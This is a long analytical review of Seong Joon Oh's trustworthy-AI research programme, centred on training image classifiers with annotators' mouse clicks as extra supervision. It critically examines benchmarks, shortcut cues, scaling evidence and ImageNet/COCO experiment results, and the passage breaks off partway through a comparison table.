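# Seong Joon Oh's Scalable Trustworthy AI programme and learning from annotation byproducts

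## The argument that trustworthy models need new kinds of training information

Scalable Trustworthy AI is a machine learning research group and the name of its research programme. Seong Joon Oh has led it since 2022, first at the University of Tübingen in Germany and since 2026 at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea. Oh completed a doctorate at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in 2018, with a thesis on the privacy and security implications of computer vision and machine learning, and then worked for three and a half years at NAVER AI Lab, part of a Korean internet company. The programme's central claim is that a model becomes trustworthy when its training includes information about how to solve a task as well as the correct answer. The group has tested this most directly by training image classifiers on annotation byproducts, which are traces, such as mouse clicks, that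 people leave while labelling images.

The Scalable Trustworthy AI group uses "trustworthy" mainly to mean that a model works under changed conditions, can explain its answers, signals when it may be wrong and does not leak private data. During its years in Tübingen, the group stressed how hard it is to understand when and why a system fails, especially in conditions that differ even slightly from those it was trained in. According to its current website, the group has turned to large language models and proposes to keep knowledge in editable modules outside the model. "Scalable" means that a solution is widely applicable and deployable at large scale. Oh also applies the term to the human guidance used to train the model, which has to be cheap enough to collect.

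Oh made the argument in a talk subtitled "beyond 'what', towards 'how'", given in October 2022 and again in February 2023, with the same abstract both times (NAVER LABS Europe, *Scalable trustworthy AI*, 2022; RIKEN AIP, *TrustML Young Scientist Seminar #53*, 2023). The "what" is the correct answer to a task, and the "how" is the evidence and reasoning a model uses to reach it. According to Oh, the field had recognised that the "how" mattered but was studying it with the same approach it had used for the "what". Researchers built a benchmark (a fixed dataset with a scoring rule), allowed every competitor the same ingredients, and ranked the results. Oh argued that this encourages increasingly complex tricks that fit the benchmark and little else, and that progress on the "how" needs new types of ingredients. Using them makes fair comparison harder, because a method with extra information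 has an advantage, but Oh called it "the only way to make the 'how' problem solvable at all".

Some evidence supports the complaint about benchmarks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook that grew out of Oh's course at Tübingen, collect cases in which years of reported progress disappeared when methods were compared fairly. In one case, the task was to locate objects in pictures using training labels that name the object but do not give its position. Papers after 2016 generally reported better results than an early method called CAM. When a team including Oh re-ran the methods under equal conditions in 2020, CAM averaged 61.2 and five later methods averaged between 59.2 and 60.9. This shows that competition between methods using the same kind of training information can give a false impression of progress. It does not show whether new kinds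 of information would produce better results, for which the textbook offers a theoretical argument.

### Why labels can leave the "how" open

A cue is a feature of the input, such as an object's shape or the background, on which a model can base its answer. For a model that recognises cars, the body of the car is a robust cue, while the motorway behind it is a spurious one because it appears with the label in many photographs but doesn't make the object a car. A spurious correlation is a link between such a cue and the label that holds in the training data but breaks where people use the model. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a model that relies on motorways can score well, even on new photographs from the same source, and then fail on a car in a field. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means performing well on data that differ systematically from the training data,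 such as photographs of cars in fields when the training photographs show them on motorways.

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose a training set contains only red circles, green triangles and blue squares, labelled 0, 1 and 2. A model can reach 100% accuracy by using either colour or shape. The book calls this underspecification, meaning that several cues fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one to use.

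Suppose the model is then tested on all nine combinations of colour and shape. A red square should be labelled 0 if the task is colour and 2 if the task is shape, and the same conflict arises for all six combinations that were missing from training. A model that always follows colour therefore gets all nine right if the task is colour, but only three if it is shape. No model can get more than twelve right across the two tasks, because its answer for each of the six new combinations can be correct under at most one of them. It must therefore get six or fewer right on at least one task. This limit holds for any training method, and adding more examples of the combinations already in the training data would not change it.

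The book restates the point with X for the input, Y for the label and Z for the cue. "Machine Learning 1.0" learns the distribution P(X, Y) from examples of inputs and labels. "Machine Learning 2.0" aims to learn P(X, Z, Y), which also includes the cue a model ought to use for a given input, but it still learns from (X, Y) examples. Many different distributions over X, Z and Y give the same distribution over X and Y. In the example, "Z is colour" and "Z is shape" produce the same pictures with the same labels, so no computation on those pairs can tell them apart. If the training set had contained many red squares, their labels would have revealed the cue. The book therefore claims only that (X, Y) data do not guarantee a solution.

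The book treats the development of a model as a closed system of information, by analogy with a closed system in thermodynamics. The system contains the dataset, the annotations, the engineers' knowledge and the inductive bias, meaning assumptions built into the model or into the preparation of the data. On this view, nothing that happens inside the system can add information, so a cleverer algorithm cannot supply what is missing. When a method appears to solve an unsolvable problem, the authors suspect a hidden ingredient, often "information leakage" from the conditions of use. This happens, for example, when researchers choose a model's settings by checking them on the test data that are supposed to be unfamiliar.

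An engineer can solve the coloured-shapes problem without new data by turning every picture grey, but the engineer has to know that shape is the task, and the pictures and labels do not contain that fact. The closed-system argument therefore does not rule out progress through algorithms. It implies that an algorithm which resolves the ambiguity carries somebody's knowledge of the task. The practical question is who should supply that knowledge. According to the book, engineers currently do so through long rounds of trial and validation. The book proposes that annotators supply it too, as part of the data.

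An added signal can be small. A single red square labelled 2 refutes the colour rule, but a large network could memorise one exception, so in practice it takes more. The problem gets harder as the share of such examples shrinks, and becomes impossible again when there are none. The book gives the real-world example of a classifier that recognises trains by the rails, which can be remedied by adding pictures of rails without a train. In the experiment the book cites, adding one such picture per class raised a measure of how well the model outlined objects by 2%, and adding a hundred per class raised it by 3%.

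However, an extra label helps only if it bears on the particular ambiguity in the training data. Writing "red" next to each red circle adds nothing, because the colour label and the task label always coincide in that training set. Marking the object's location would separate a car from the motorway, but it would not separate colour from shape, because they occupy the same pixels.

### Which cue a network ends up using

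Underspecification would matter less if networks happened to rely on the cue people intend. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) examined this with simple synthetic images in which any one of colour, scale, shape and orientation was enough to predict the label. They trained a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network (ResNet20) and a vision transformer ten times each from different starting points, then tested them on images in which the cues pointed to different labels.

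All three types followed colour almost perfectly. In the feed-forward network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues fell to 33.3%, the figure calculated above for a model that uses colour alone. ResNet20 was less extreme, preferring colour, then scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale took its place. The textbook says the complete order holds for any architecture, which slightly overstates the main experiment's results. There is strong evidence that colour comes first across architectures, but the evidence for the order of the rest comes mostly from ResNet20.

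Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to the complexity of the cues. They estimated a cue's complexity by the size of the smallest network that could memorise the corresponding labels: about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Earlier theory holds that the probability of obtaining a function by setting a network's parameters at random falls exponentially with the function's complexity. Solutions that use a simple cue therefore take up far more of the parameter space that training searches. The measurements mostly agree with this, but shape came ahead of scale in a test of how far one can disturb a solution before retraining leads to a different cue.

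On photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, the networks tended to rely on ethnicity. None of the three cues fully accounted for their accuracy, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled. Networks therefore default to the simple cue, whether or not it is reliable or acceptable, and the researchers conclude that people may need to give them additional guidance.

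### Simple methods and the DomainBed comparison

The guidance also has to work on large, real-world datasets. Mucsányi and colleagues note that research on trustworthiness often uses toy datasets, with up to about 100,000 small examples and labels for every attribute. A complicated method can do very well on these because researchers can tune its many settings in quick experiments. With a million or more large images, a single trial may take days or weeks, and good labels are scarce. Mucsányi and colleagues recommend using toy data to understand why a method works, then removing the unnecessary parts and applying the simpler method to the large data.

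As evidence that simple methods hold up they cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It used DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all domains but one and tested on the one left out. Plain training, which pools the data and minimises the average error, competed with eight methods designed for the purpose, in a study of 45,900 networks. The results depend on which data the researchers used to choose each method's settings:

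| Data used to choose settings | Plain training, average | Specialised methods, average | Plain training, Colored MNIST | Best specialised method, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back data from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5–67.2% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Data from the test domain ("oracle") | 68.9% | 68.2–69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The textbook prints the oracle results, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid way of benchmarking because they draw on the test domain. By the textbook's own definition, this is information leakage. In both rows, however, no specialised method beat a well-tuned baseline by as much as one percentage point on average.

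The Colored MNIST columns are perhaps more interesting for Oh's thesis, because there an algorithm helped only when information came from outside the training domains. The dataset contains handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading cue, so it comes closest to the example of the coloured shapes. No method got past 52.0% with settings chosen on the training domains, but one reached 70.2% when each method could try 20 settings on the test domain.

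Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were careful not to claim that the specialised methods could never beat plain training, and later methods did. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues repeated the comparison on five of the datasets, starting from a CLIP-type model, which learns from hundreds of millions of pictures and captions from the web. Plain further training averaged 65.5% and the best newer method 78.1%.

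Much of the gain, however, came from preserving what the model had already learned. The pretrained model scored 71.5% without further training, so plain training had made it worse. Teterwak and colleagues separated the test images by how closely the pretrained model had matched each image to its correct label. The best single method reached 84.7% on well-matched images and 57.1% on poorly matched ones, where plain training reached 47.0%. The newer methods still helped on the poorly matched images, but accuracy depended mostly on what the pretrained model had already learned.

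### Whether scale is enough

That result points to the main rival view, that more ordinary data and larger scale make models robust without any special signal. There is a good case for this view, because underspecification is a problem of narrow datasets. A collection of hundreds of millions of pictures includes some trains in museums and some cars in fields, so many spurious correlations break without deliberate intervention. Mucsányi and colleagues grant that if a face recognition system had been trained on everyone in the world, its ability to generalise to strangers would no longer matter.

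Recent measurements support this. *TuringViT* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the training recipe fixed while increasing the number of image-text pairs from 20 million to 850 million. Performance improved throughout, most clearly on test sets designed to defeat ordinary classifiers, and showed no sign of levelling off. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and Wattenhofer (2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against noise, masking, changes of style and other disturbances. Ten times more data lowered the success rate of these disturbances by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%.

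Oh's side can answer that more than the quantity of data changed. Zimmerli and Wattenhofer found that some models trained on carefully selected images outperformed others trained on far larger but less selected collections, and they judge that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than scale. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) ranked models by OOD accuracy, 14 of the top 15 had learned from images together with text. The best of these scored 0.87, while the best model trained on a large collection of images alone scored 0.79, a difference the paper attributes partly to language. A caption describes much more than a class label does, so it may count as the new kind of information Oh was asking for. I think this supports the programme only to a limited extent, though, because the captions came from the web and no annotator had to record a cue.

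High scores on the older OOD tests may also reflect familiarity more than an ability to handle new kinds of images. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that these tests were built as departures from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A sketch is unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet, but much less so to one trained on the web. Scale has not eliminated reliance on spurious cues either. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 spurious patterns and found that even the best often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples aimed at some patterns helped with others the models had not seen, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

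Oh's group has also challenged the scaling argument directly. The description of Oh's spring 2026 course, KAIST AI's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), lists novel combinations of concepts among the things large general-purpose models still handle badly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) provide the evidence in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They trained networks on some combinations of two attributes, such as colour and shape, and tested them on the rest. Even with four times more data of the same kind, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations.

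That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because each colour in this experiment appeared with only one shape. As in the coloured-shapes problem, more data of the same kind could not have helped, whereas advocates of scale have in mind data that grow more varied as they grow. A second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, had three values per attribute and trained the networks on two combinations for each value, so the labels did distinguish the attributes. Accuracy at recognising coloured digits still fell by about 78% on the unseen combinations. But once training covered more than three quarters of the combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. Large pretrained models did better than networks trained from scratch, but they too improved as the combinations became more varied.

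These findings support Oh's view that adding more data has limits. They are weaker evidence for the need to record cues, because the remedy that worked was a wider range of labelled pictures. The web is unlikely to provide that range for rare combinations. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives never occur in it, including plausible ones such as "tiny seat". Somebody has to supply either the missing pictures or information about the right cue, and the better choice depends largely on what each costs to collect.

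## What annotators' clicks reveal about an image

Annotation byproducts, the traces annotators leave besides the label, may show which cue in an image a classifier should use, at little extra cost. When a worker clicks on a photograph to mark it as a border collie, dataset builders normally keep the label and discard traces such as the exact point of the click, the path of the mouse, the delay before the click and any change of mind. In *Neglected Free Lunch*, Han, Choe and colleagues (2023), including Oh, proposed training image classifiers on these traces together with the labels, which they called learning using annotation byproducts (LUAB).

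Annotation byproducts are an example of privileged information, which is available to a model during training but not when it is used. Earlier researchers tracked annotators' eyes with costly, intrusive equipment or paid people separately to click on objects. Han and colleagues looked for the same kind of information in the ordinary labelling of more than a million images.

### Two labelling interfaces

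Annotation byproducts depend on the labelling interface. Han and colleagues reproduced two common designs, one from ImageNet and one from COCO, a dataset of scenes that usually contain several objects.

ImageNet annotators use a browsing interface. Each page shows a grid of 48 candidate pictures for one class, with an instruction such as "Select images with French Bulldogs". The worker clicks on every picture that matches and submits the page. Clicking anywhere on a picture selects it, so the worker doesn't need to aim at the dog.

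COCO's tagging interface shows one picture at a time. The worker looks through 80 object classes, sorted into 11 groups, and labels each class present by dragging its icon onto an object of that class, so giving a label requires choosing a location. Each class gets one icon, so a picture with several cars gets only one car icon.

The software recorded the following:

| | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|
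| Clicks and icons | Position and time of every click, including clicks that cancel a selection | Position, time and class of every icon added, moved or removed |
| Mouse | Timed path over each picture, with the times of entering and leaving it | Timed path over the picture |
| Page | Size and position of each picture, page number | Size of the picture, page number, groups of classes viewed, use of the keyboard, total time |
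| Worker | Coded identifiers for the worker and the task | Coded identifiers for the worker and the task |

In a sample record from NAVER AI's released *ImageNet Annotation Tool*, the worker clicks near the centre of a picture 0.34 seconds after the cursor enters it, and the cursor leaves 0.42 seconds after the click.

### Labelling the images again

The original ImageNet project had saved only whether workers selected each picture, so Han and colleagues had to repeat the labelling. They hired workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They modelled their interface on the one in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). That paper had repeated ImageNet's labelling procedure to build a new test set and documented the procedure more fully than the original project had.

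The workers saw all 1,281,167 training images, mixed with new pictures from the photo site Flickr at a ratio of one to three. In the first round they selected 71.8% of the training images, close to the 71% that Recht and colleagues had found for ImageNet's validation images. Han and colleagues then showed the remaining images to workers a second time, which raised the total to 86.7%. In this round workers selected just over half of the images that one worker had passed over, which suggests that many of the first refusals were oversights. Some of the rest are borderline cases or are mislabelled in ImageNet.

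Some trace exists for 99.3% of the training images, but this figure includes images that the cursor only crossed on its way elsewhere. Only the 86.7% that workers selected have a final click, which Han and colleagues later used as a training target. The work cost $24,365, including Amazon's fee. Each image had one annotator, except in the second round. Using ten, as in the original procedure, would have cost about $240,000.

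For COCO, workers labelled 82,765 of the 82,783 training images from the 2014 edition in four days, for $9,936. They found only 61.9% of the classes present. They tended to miss small objects, but they did well on sports equipment given its size, and they often overlooked beds and dining tables. A low rate is normal when one person has to list everything in a scene. The original project had eight workers label each image, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts that stage alone at 20,000 hours of work.

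### How well the traces locate objects

Han and colleagues checked the ImageNet clicks against bounding boxes, the rectangles drawn around objects, which exist for 42% of the training images. The worker's final click fell inside the box 82.9% of the time. For COCO, they used masks, which trace an object's outline pixel by pixel, and 92.3% of the icons landed on the right object. The COCO test is stricter because a box also includes some of the background.

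ImageNet photographs usually have a large object in the middle, so even a point chosen without looking at the picture often falls inside the box. A random point does so 48.2% of the time, and the exact centre of the picture does so 83.9% of the time, slightly more often than the workers' clicks.

The clicks look better on the 16.1% of images where the centre misses the box. There they hit it 56.5% of the time. From these figures one can work out how the clicks did on the other images, assuming that all the percentages describe the same set. The off-centre images contribute 0.161 × 0.565, or 9.1 percentage points, to the overall 82.9%. The other 73.8 points must come from the 83.9% of images where the centre hits, so the clicks hit about 88% of those (73.8 ÷ 83.9). All the images then divide as follows:

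| | Click hits the box | Click misses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Centre hits the box | 73.8% | 10.1% |
| Centre misses the box | 9.1% | 7.0% |

Replacing the centre with the worker's click would therefore correct the location in about one image in eleven and make it wrong in about one in ten. Han and colleagues see "great information content" in the clicks' 56.5%, since the centre scores zero on those images. That comparison favours the clicks, because they chose images where the centre fails. But a single box that misses the centre can cover at most half the image, so random points would generally score below 56.5% too, and the clicks do follow the object, though with a lot of noise.

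Counting hits also leaves out some of the information a click can add. A click in the middle of the object is a better guide to its location than a picture centre that lies just inside the edge of the box, yet both count as hits. The centre is also the same point in every picture, so a model cannot learn from it how locations differ between pictures. ImageNet's clicks do add information, but the amount is modest and much of it comes from a minority of the images.

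COCO's icons probably add more information about where objects are than ImageNet's clicks do. More than 30% of ImageNet's boxes have their centre in the middle 0.82% of the image, compared with less than 4% of COCO's. Always guessing the middle would presumably work much less well on COCO.

Han and colleagues describe the byproducts as a rough record of human attention, but the clicks also partly reflect hand movement. ImageNet clicks lean towards the top right of the object, with a long tail in that direction. The researchers suspect this is because workers moving along the rows of the grid enter a picture from the top and leave it on the right. They found no such bias in COCO, perhaps because dragging an icon onto an object takes more care.

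When the mouse cursor enters a picture, it is inside the object's box only 39.3% of the time, but this rises to more than 80% during the last tenth of its path before the click. A few points from the end of the path might therefore indicate the object's extent as well as its position. In COCO, workers placed 94% of the icons once and never touched them again, so corrections record hesitation for only a small share of the objects.

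### Whether the traces are free

Han and colleagues call the clicks cost-free because workers have to click on a picture to select it. This is nearly right for a project that records clicks from the start, but a finished dataset has to be relabelled to get them, and the two relabelled collections together cost about $34,300. Collecting clicks still took much less time than drawing masks would have. The ImageNet relabelling took roughly six seconds of approved work per training image, including the time spent on the Flickr pictures and the second round, while drawing one mask takes about 80 seconds.

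Workers might need prompting to click on the object more often. In a pilot study, Han and colleagues changed the cursor to a red circle and told workers to "click on the object of interest". The share of clicks on the object rose from 70.7% to 91.7%, while the time per page rose by only 3.5%, from 2.02 to 2.09 minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, this instruction turns the click from an accidental byproduct into a simple, deliberate location label.

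It therefore matters which version the full run used, but Han and colleagues do not say. The released tool offers both cursors. In the interface pictured in the paper, workers are told only to select the matching images, and Han and colleagues propose prompting workers as a future way to reduce the bias towards the top right. These last two details suggest that the full run used the ordinary version. Its accuracy of 82.9% lies between the two pilot results, so it does not show which version was used.

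The 92.3% accuracy on COCO may be higher than a team labelling new pictures could expect, because Han and colleagues rejected any 20-picture task in which fewer than 75% of the icons fell on the existing masks. A team with new pictures would have no masks to check against. However, the researchers rejected 365 tasks for all reasons combined and accepted 4,140. If every icon in the rejected tasks had missed its object, and those tasks held as many icons per task as the others, overall accuracy would still have been about 85%. A new project could also draw masks for a small sample and use them to check its workers.

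Han and colleagues rejected ImageNet tasks in which the annotator selected fewer than 30 of the 480 pictures or recovered less than a third of the known ImageNet pictures. The second rule relied on the existing labels, but the rules did not test where a click landed. The *Appendix for Neglected Free Lunch* states that about 360 of the 480 pictures came from ImageNet, which contradicts the one-to-three ratio in the main text. The number of approved tasks fits the main text's ratio, which would mean about 120 pictures came from ImageNet.

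Placing icons was already part of COCO's original task, so Han and colleagues did not add that work. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, workers in the next stage saw the location an earlier worker had marked, which helped them find the object quickly. Han and colleagues argue that this is typical of tagging, because a reviewer who reads "chopsticks" beside a photograph of a cluttered kitchen needs to know where to look. The makers of two other large datasets, LVIS and Objects365, also collected locations along with their labels. Marking a location still takes time, but the project needs it anyway. An interface in which workers tick names on a list would produce no locations.

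Han and colleagues also reply that their experiments give a lower bound on the value of byproducts, because they collected one annotation per image while the original projects collected eight or ten. This is plausible for random errors, which would partly cancel out over several clicks on the same image. More workers would also find more of COCO's objects. But extra clicks would not remove a bias most workers share, such as the one towards the top right. The researchers did not measure what further annotations would add, so the lower bound is untested.

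### Workers' pay and privacy

Workers earned $1.50 for ten ImageNet pages and $2.00 for 20 COCO pictures. At the median completion times of 9.0 and 12.1 minutes, they made $10.00 and $9.92 an hour, above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Anyone who took more than about 12.4 minutes on an ImageNet task earned less than the minimum, and at the pilot's pace of two minutes a page the rate would have been about $4.50 an hour. Han and colleagues caution that their time measurements are noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) reports paying $0.23 for a page of 48 pictures, compared with $0.15 a page here, so that most workers would earn at least $9 an hour. Han and colleagues paid only for approved work and rejected 7.8% of the ImageNet tasks.

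An ethics board at one of the researchers' institutions approved the data collection. Before releasing the data, the team replaced worker identifiers with hashed codes that nobody can directly reverse. The codes still link all of one worker's records within a dataset. Han and colleagues consider these links useful, for example to discount a worker who always clicks near the centre, but the links also let someone assemble a timed record of how one person moves a mouse and makes decisions. The researchers warn that byproducts may expose annotators' private information and that other data collectors may be tempted to record more of it. They urge collectors not to gather or exploit such information and to ask for annotators' consent "whenever appropriate", which leaves collectors to decide when consent is necessary.

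## What training on the clicks achieved

Han and colleagues trained image classifiers on the recorded clicks as well as the labels, and compared them with classifiers trained on the labels alone. The clicks made the models slightly more accurate and slightly less dependent on backgrounds. Part of the benefit came simply from giving the network a second task, since even randomly placed points helped some models.

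### Predicting the click as a second task

The method is a form of learning using privileged information, which Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist introduced in 2009. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) compares such information to a teacher's explanations. In one of Vapnik's examples, the task was to recognise images of digits, and the privileged information was a poetic description of each image. According to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013), these descriptions helped more than sharper versions of the images did. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) tried attributes, object boxes and text as aids to object recognition. The original framework, as that paper notes, gives no rule for which kinds of information are useful, so only experiments can show whether mouse clicks are.

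A common way to teach a neural network privileged information is to make the network predict it. Han and colleagues added an output head, a small final layer that predicts where the annotator clicked, beside the usual one that predicts the class. Training then minimises

loss = L(g(f(X)), Y) + λ · D(h(f(X)), Z)

Here f turns the picture X into features, g predicts the class from those features, and h predicts the point. Y is the correct label and Z is the recorded click, given as fractions of the picture's width and height. L is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the weight of the point-prediction task. D is the smooth-L1 distance, which for each coordinate is half the squared error when the error is below 1 and grows more slowly above that.

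Suppose the annotator clicked at (0.6, 0.4) and the network predicts (0.5, 0.5). Each coordinate is off by 0.1 and contributes 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005, so the total distance is 0.01. Multiplied by λ = 10, the value used for ImageNet, this adds 0.1 to the loss.

Images without a recorded click contribute only to the classification loss. For COCO, the network has one extra head per class, and the second loss term averages the distances for the classes present. The extra heads are no longer needed after training, so the finished model has the same size and speed as an ordinary classifier and doesn't need clicks for new images.

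The two tasks share the features f. To predict the click, these features have to carry information about where the object is, and Han and colleagues expect this to steer the classifier towards the object and away from the background. But the loss doesn't force g to use that information. To check, they used CAM, the early localisation method, to find which parts of each picture a ResNet50 relied on. Training with clicks raised its accuracy at locating ImageNet objects from 46.8% to 48.4%, so the classifier's focus shifted slightly towards the object.

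### Results on ImageNet

Han and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (ResNets) and three vision transformers (ViTs) with and without clicks. They measured ordinary accuracy and performance on unusual pictures. ObjectNet contains photographs of objects from controlled viewpoints against controlled backgrounds. SI-Score contains images of objects pasted onto other backgrounds, with varied size, location or rotation.

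| Model | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy with clicks | Change on ObjectNet | Average change on SI-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 72.1% | 72.2% | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| ResNet50 | 77.4% | 77.5% | +0.7 | +1.4 |
| ResNet101 | 78.2% | 78.6% | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| ResNet152 | 79.0% | 79.2% | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| ViT-Ti | 72.8% | 72.9% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| ViT-S | 80.3% | 80.6% | +1.1 | +0.8 |
| ViT-B | 81.6% | 82.5% | +3.3 | +0.8 |

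All 21 SI-Score results improved, by 0.1 to 2.0 points. The Background Challenge, which also pastes objects onto other backgrounds, gave two scores per model, and 12 of the 14 improved. The accuracy gap caused by changing the background narrowed for every model, while accuracy on the challenge fell for ResNet18 and ResNet101 and rose for the other five.

Five more test sets contained images that differed from the training data in other ways, such as sketches, corrupted pictures and photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Han and colleagues count improvements in 30 of the 35 comparisons, but their results show 28 gains, two ties and five losses, so the 30 evidently includes the ties.

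Many of the gains are so small that they might disappear in a second training run. A gain of 0.1 points on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images means 50 more correct answers, and Han and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs. The best evidence that the effect is real is that all seven models gained. If clicks made no difference and each model were equally likely to end up ahead or behind, that would happen about once in 128 attempts. The 21 SI-Score results add less evidence than 21 independent results would, because they come from the same seven pairs of models.

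Another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary. Han and colleagues used the click to decide which part of the picture's features the network should emphasise, which raised ResNet50's accuracy from 77.2% to 77.4%. The labels-only ResNet50 in that experiment scored 28.8% on the Background Challenge, compared with 26.7% for its counterpart in the main experiment. The set-ups may have differed slightly, but the 2.1-point difference is three times what the clicks added to ResNet50's score in the main experiment.

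A comparison of loss functions supports the same conclusion. As long as errors stay below 1, replacing the smooth-L1 distance with the squared error doubles the weight of the click task, and another variant halves it. ResNet50 gained 1.6 points on SI-Score's location test with the original weight, 0.7 with double the weight and 0.1 with half. Either the benefit depends closely on the weight, λ, or much of the difference is noise. A third variant, which weighted small errors up to ten times as heavily, reduced ImageNet accuracy to 76.5%, below the 77.4% of the model trained without clicks.

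Clicks helped the smaller transformers more under a simpler training recipe. The main experiments used strong augmentation, which alters the training pictures in ways such as distorting them, erasing patches or blending two together. Without most of these techniques, clicks raised the accuracy of ViT-Ti from 71.8% to 73.0% and of ViT-S from 74.1% to 75.3%. ViT-S also gained between 3.9 and 4.9 points on the three SI-Score tests. Han and colleagues conclude that clicks matter more when training is less optimised, but the larger ViT-B gained 0.8 points in accuracy, slightly less than under the strong recipe, and lost 0.2 points on two of the SI-Score tests.

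The training recipe affects a classifier's accuracy much more than the clicks do. Strong augmentation alone raised ViT-S from 74.1% to 80.3%, about five times the gain from clicks under the simple recipe, and it required no information from annotators.

Training with clicks could also slightly reduce the number of images needed. A ViT-Ti trained with clicks on 95% of the images reached 72.9% accuracy, about the same as the 72.8% reached by one trained without clicks on all the images.

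### How much the location contributed

A second task can help a network even if its content is useless, for example by making it harder to fit accidental details of the training pictures. Han and colleagues therefore trained control models on a randomly placed point for each image, with the same loss. A network can't predict such a point from the picture, so unless it memorises the points, it does best by always predicting the middle.

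The table gives accuracy for ImageNet and mean average precision for COCO. Mean average precision is a score out of 100 for how well the model ranks pictures that contain a class above those that don't.

| Dataset and model | Labels only | Random points | Annotators' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Ti, simple recipe | 71.8 | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-S, simple recipe | 74.1 | 74.8 | 75.3 |
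| COCO, ResNet18 | 67.9 | 67.8 | 68.0 |
| COCO, ResNet50 | 73.0 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| COCO, ResNet152 | 73.3 | 74.6 | 75.4 |
| COCO, ViT-Ti | 72.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| COCO, ViT-S | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| COCO, ViT-B | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.5 |

Han and colleagues attribute the improvements to the location information rather than to the second task. The table only partly supports this. Random locations, which carry no information about the object, produced 0.7 of the 1.2 points that ViT-S gained on ImageNet and 1.3 of the 2.1 points that ResNet152 gained on COCO, more than half in both cases.

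The annotators' click locations beat random locations in all nine comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 512 attempts. Location therefore seems to help, typically by about half a point, with most margins between 0.2 and 0.8 points.

ViT-B's 3.0-point margin over random points on COCO overstates the benefit of the icons, because random points made that model worse. Compared with labels alone, the icons added 1.1 points. Random points may have hurt because Han and colleagues gave the second task a weight of 50 for the larger COCO networks, and a heavily weighted task that the network cannot learn may interfere with the first.

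The background tests are stronger evidence that the clicks' location mattered. Under the simple recipe, ViT-S gained 13.2 points in total across the three SI-Score tests with clicks and 4.5 with random locations. For ResNet50, clicks raised the total by 4.1 points, while random locations lowered it slightly. On ObjectNet, however, random locations produced 1.9 points of ViT-Ti's 2.0-point gain. On COCO, Han and colleagues used two measures of how much a model's recognition of one object depended on others that often appear beside it, as a keyboard does beside a monitor. Training with icons reduced this dependence for all six models on both measures, by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

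Two controls are missing. One is a random-point comparison for ViT-B, which gained the most accuracy of the models trained on ImageNet with the strong recipe. Without it, the results don't show how much of ViT-B's rise from 81.6% to 82.5% came from the location of the clicks.

Han and colleagues also did not train a model on centre points, although the centre of an ImageNet photograph falls inside the object's box about as often as a worker's click does. The centre is the same point in every full picture, but the network trains on random crops. If the target moves with the crop, the original centre lands in a different place each time and usually still marks the object. A network could then learn something about location from a point that requires no annotator. Until someone trains a model on centre points, the ImageNet results cannot show that the workers' clicks were necessary. The COCO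 results are less open to this objection because COCO's objects are more spread out.

### Clicks compared with object masks

Other researchers have tried to make classifiers rely less on the background by using object masks, which take about 80 seconds each to make. Han and colleagues put the time for an ImageNet label, including the click recorded with it, at 1.13 seconds. They compare their results with those of RobustViT, a method introduced in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022).

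RobustViT starts from a trained transformer and computes a relevance map, which estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the answer. Further training lowers the relevance of the background and raises that of the object, while a third loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. RobustViT therefore directly targets which parts of the picture the model relies on, whereas the click loss influences this only through shared features.

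The comparison below uses ViT-B models trained with the same general recipe. The last column comes from masks that Chefer and colleagues generated automatically.

| Change in points | Clicks | Hand-drawn masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | +5.0 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Sketches | +2.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| ObjectNet | +3.3 | +4.5 | +4.9 |
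| SI-Score, size | +0.5 | +3.4 | +4.7 |
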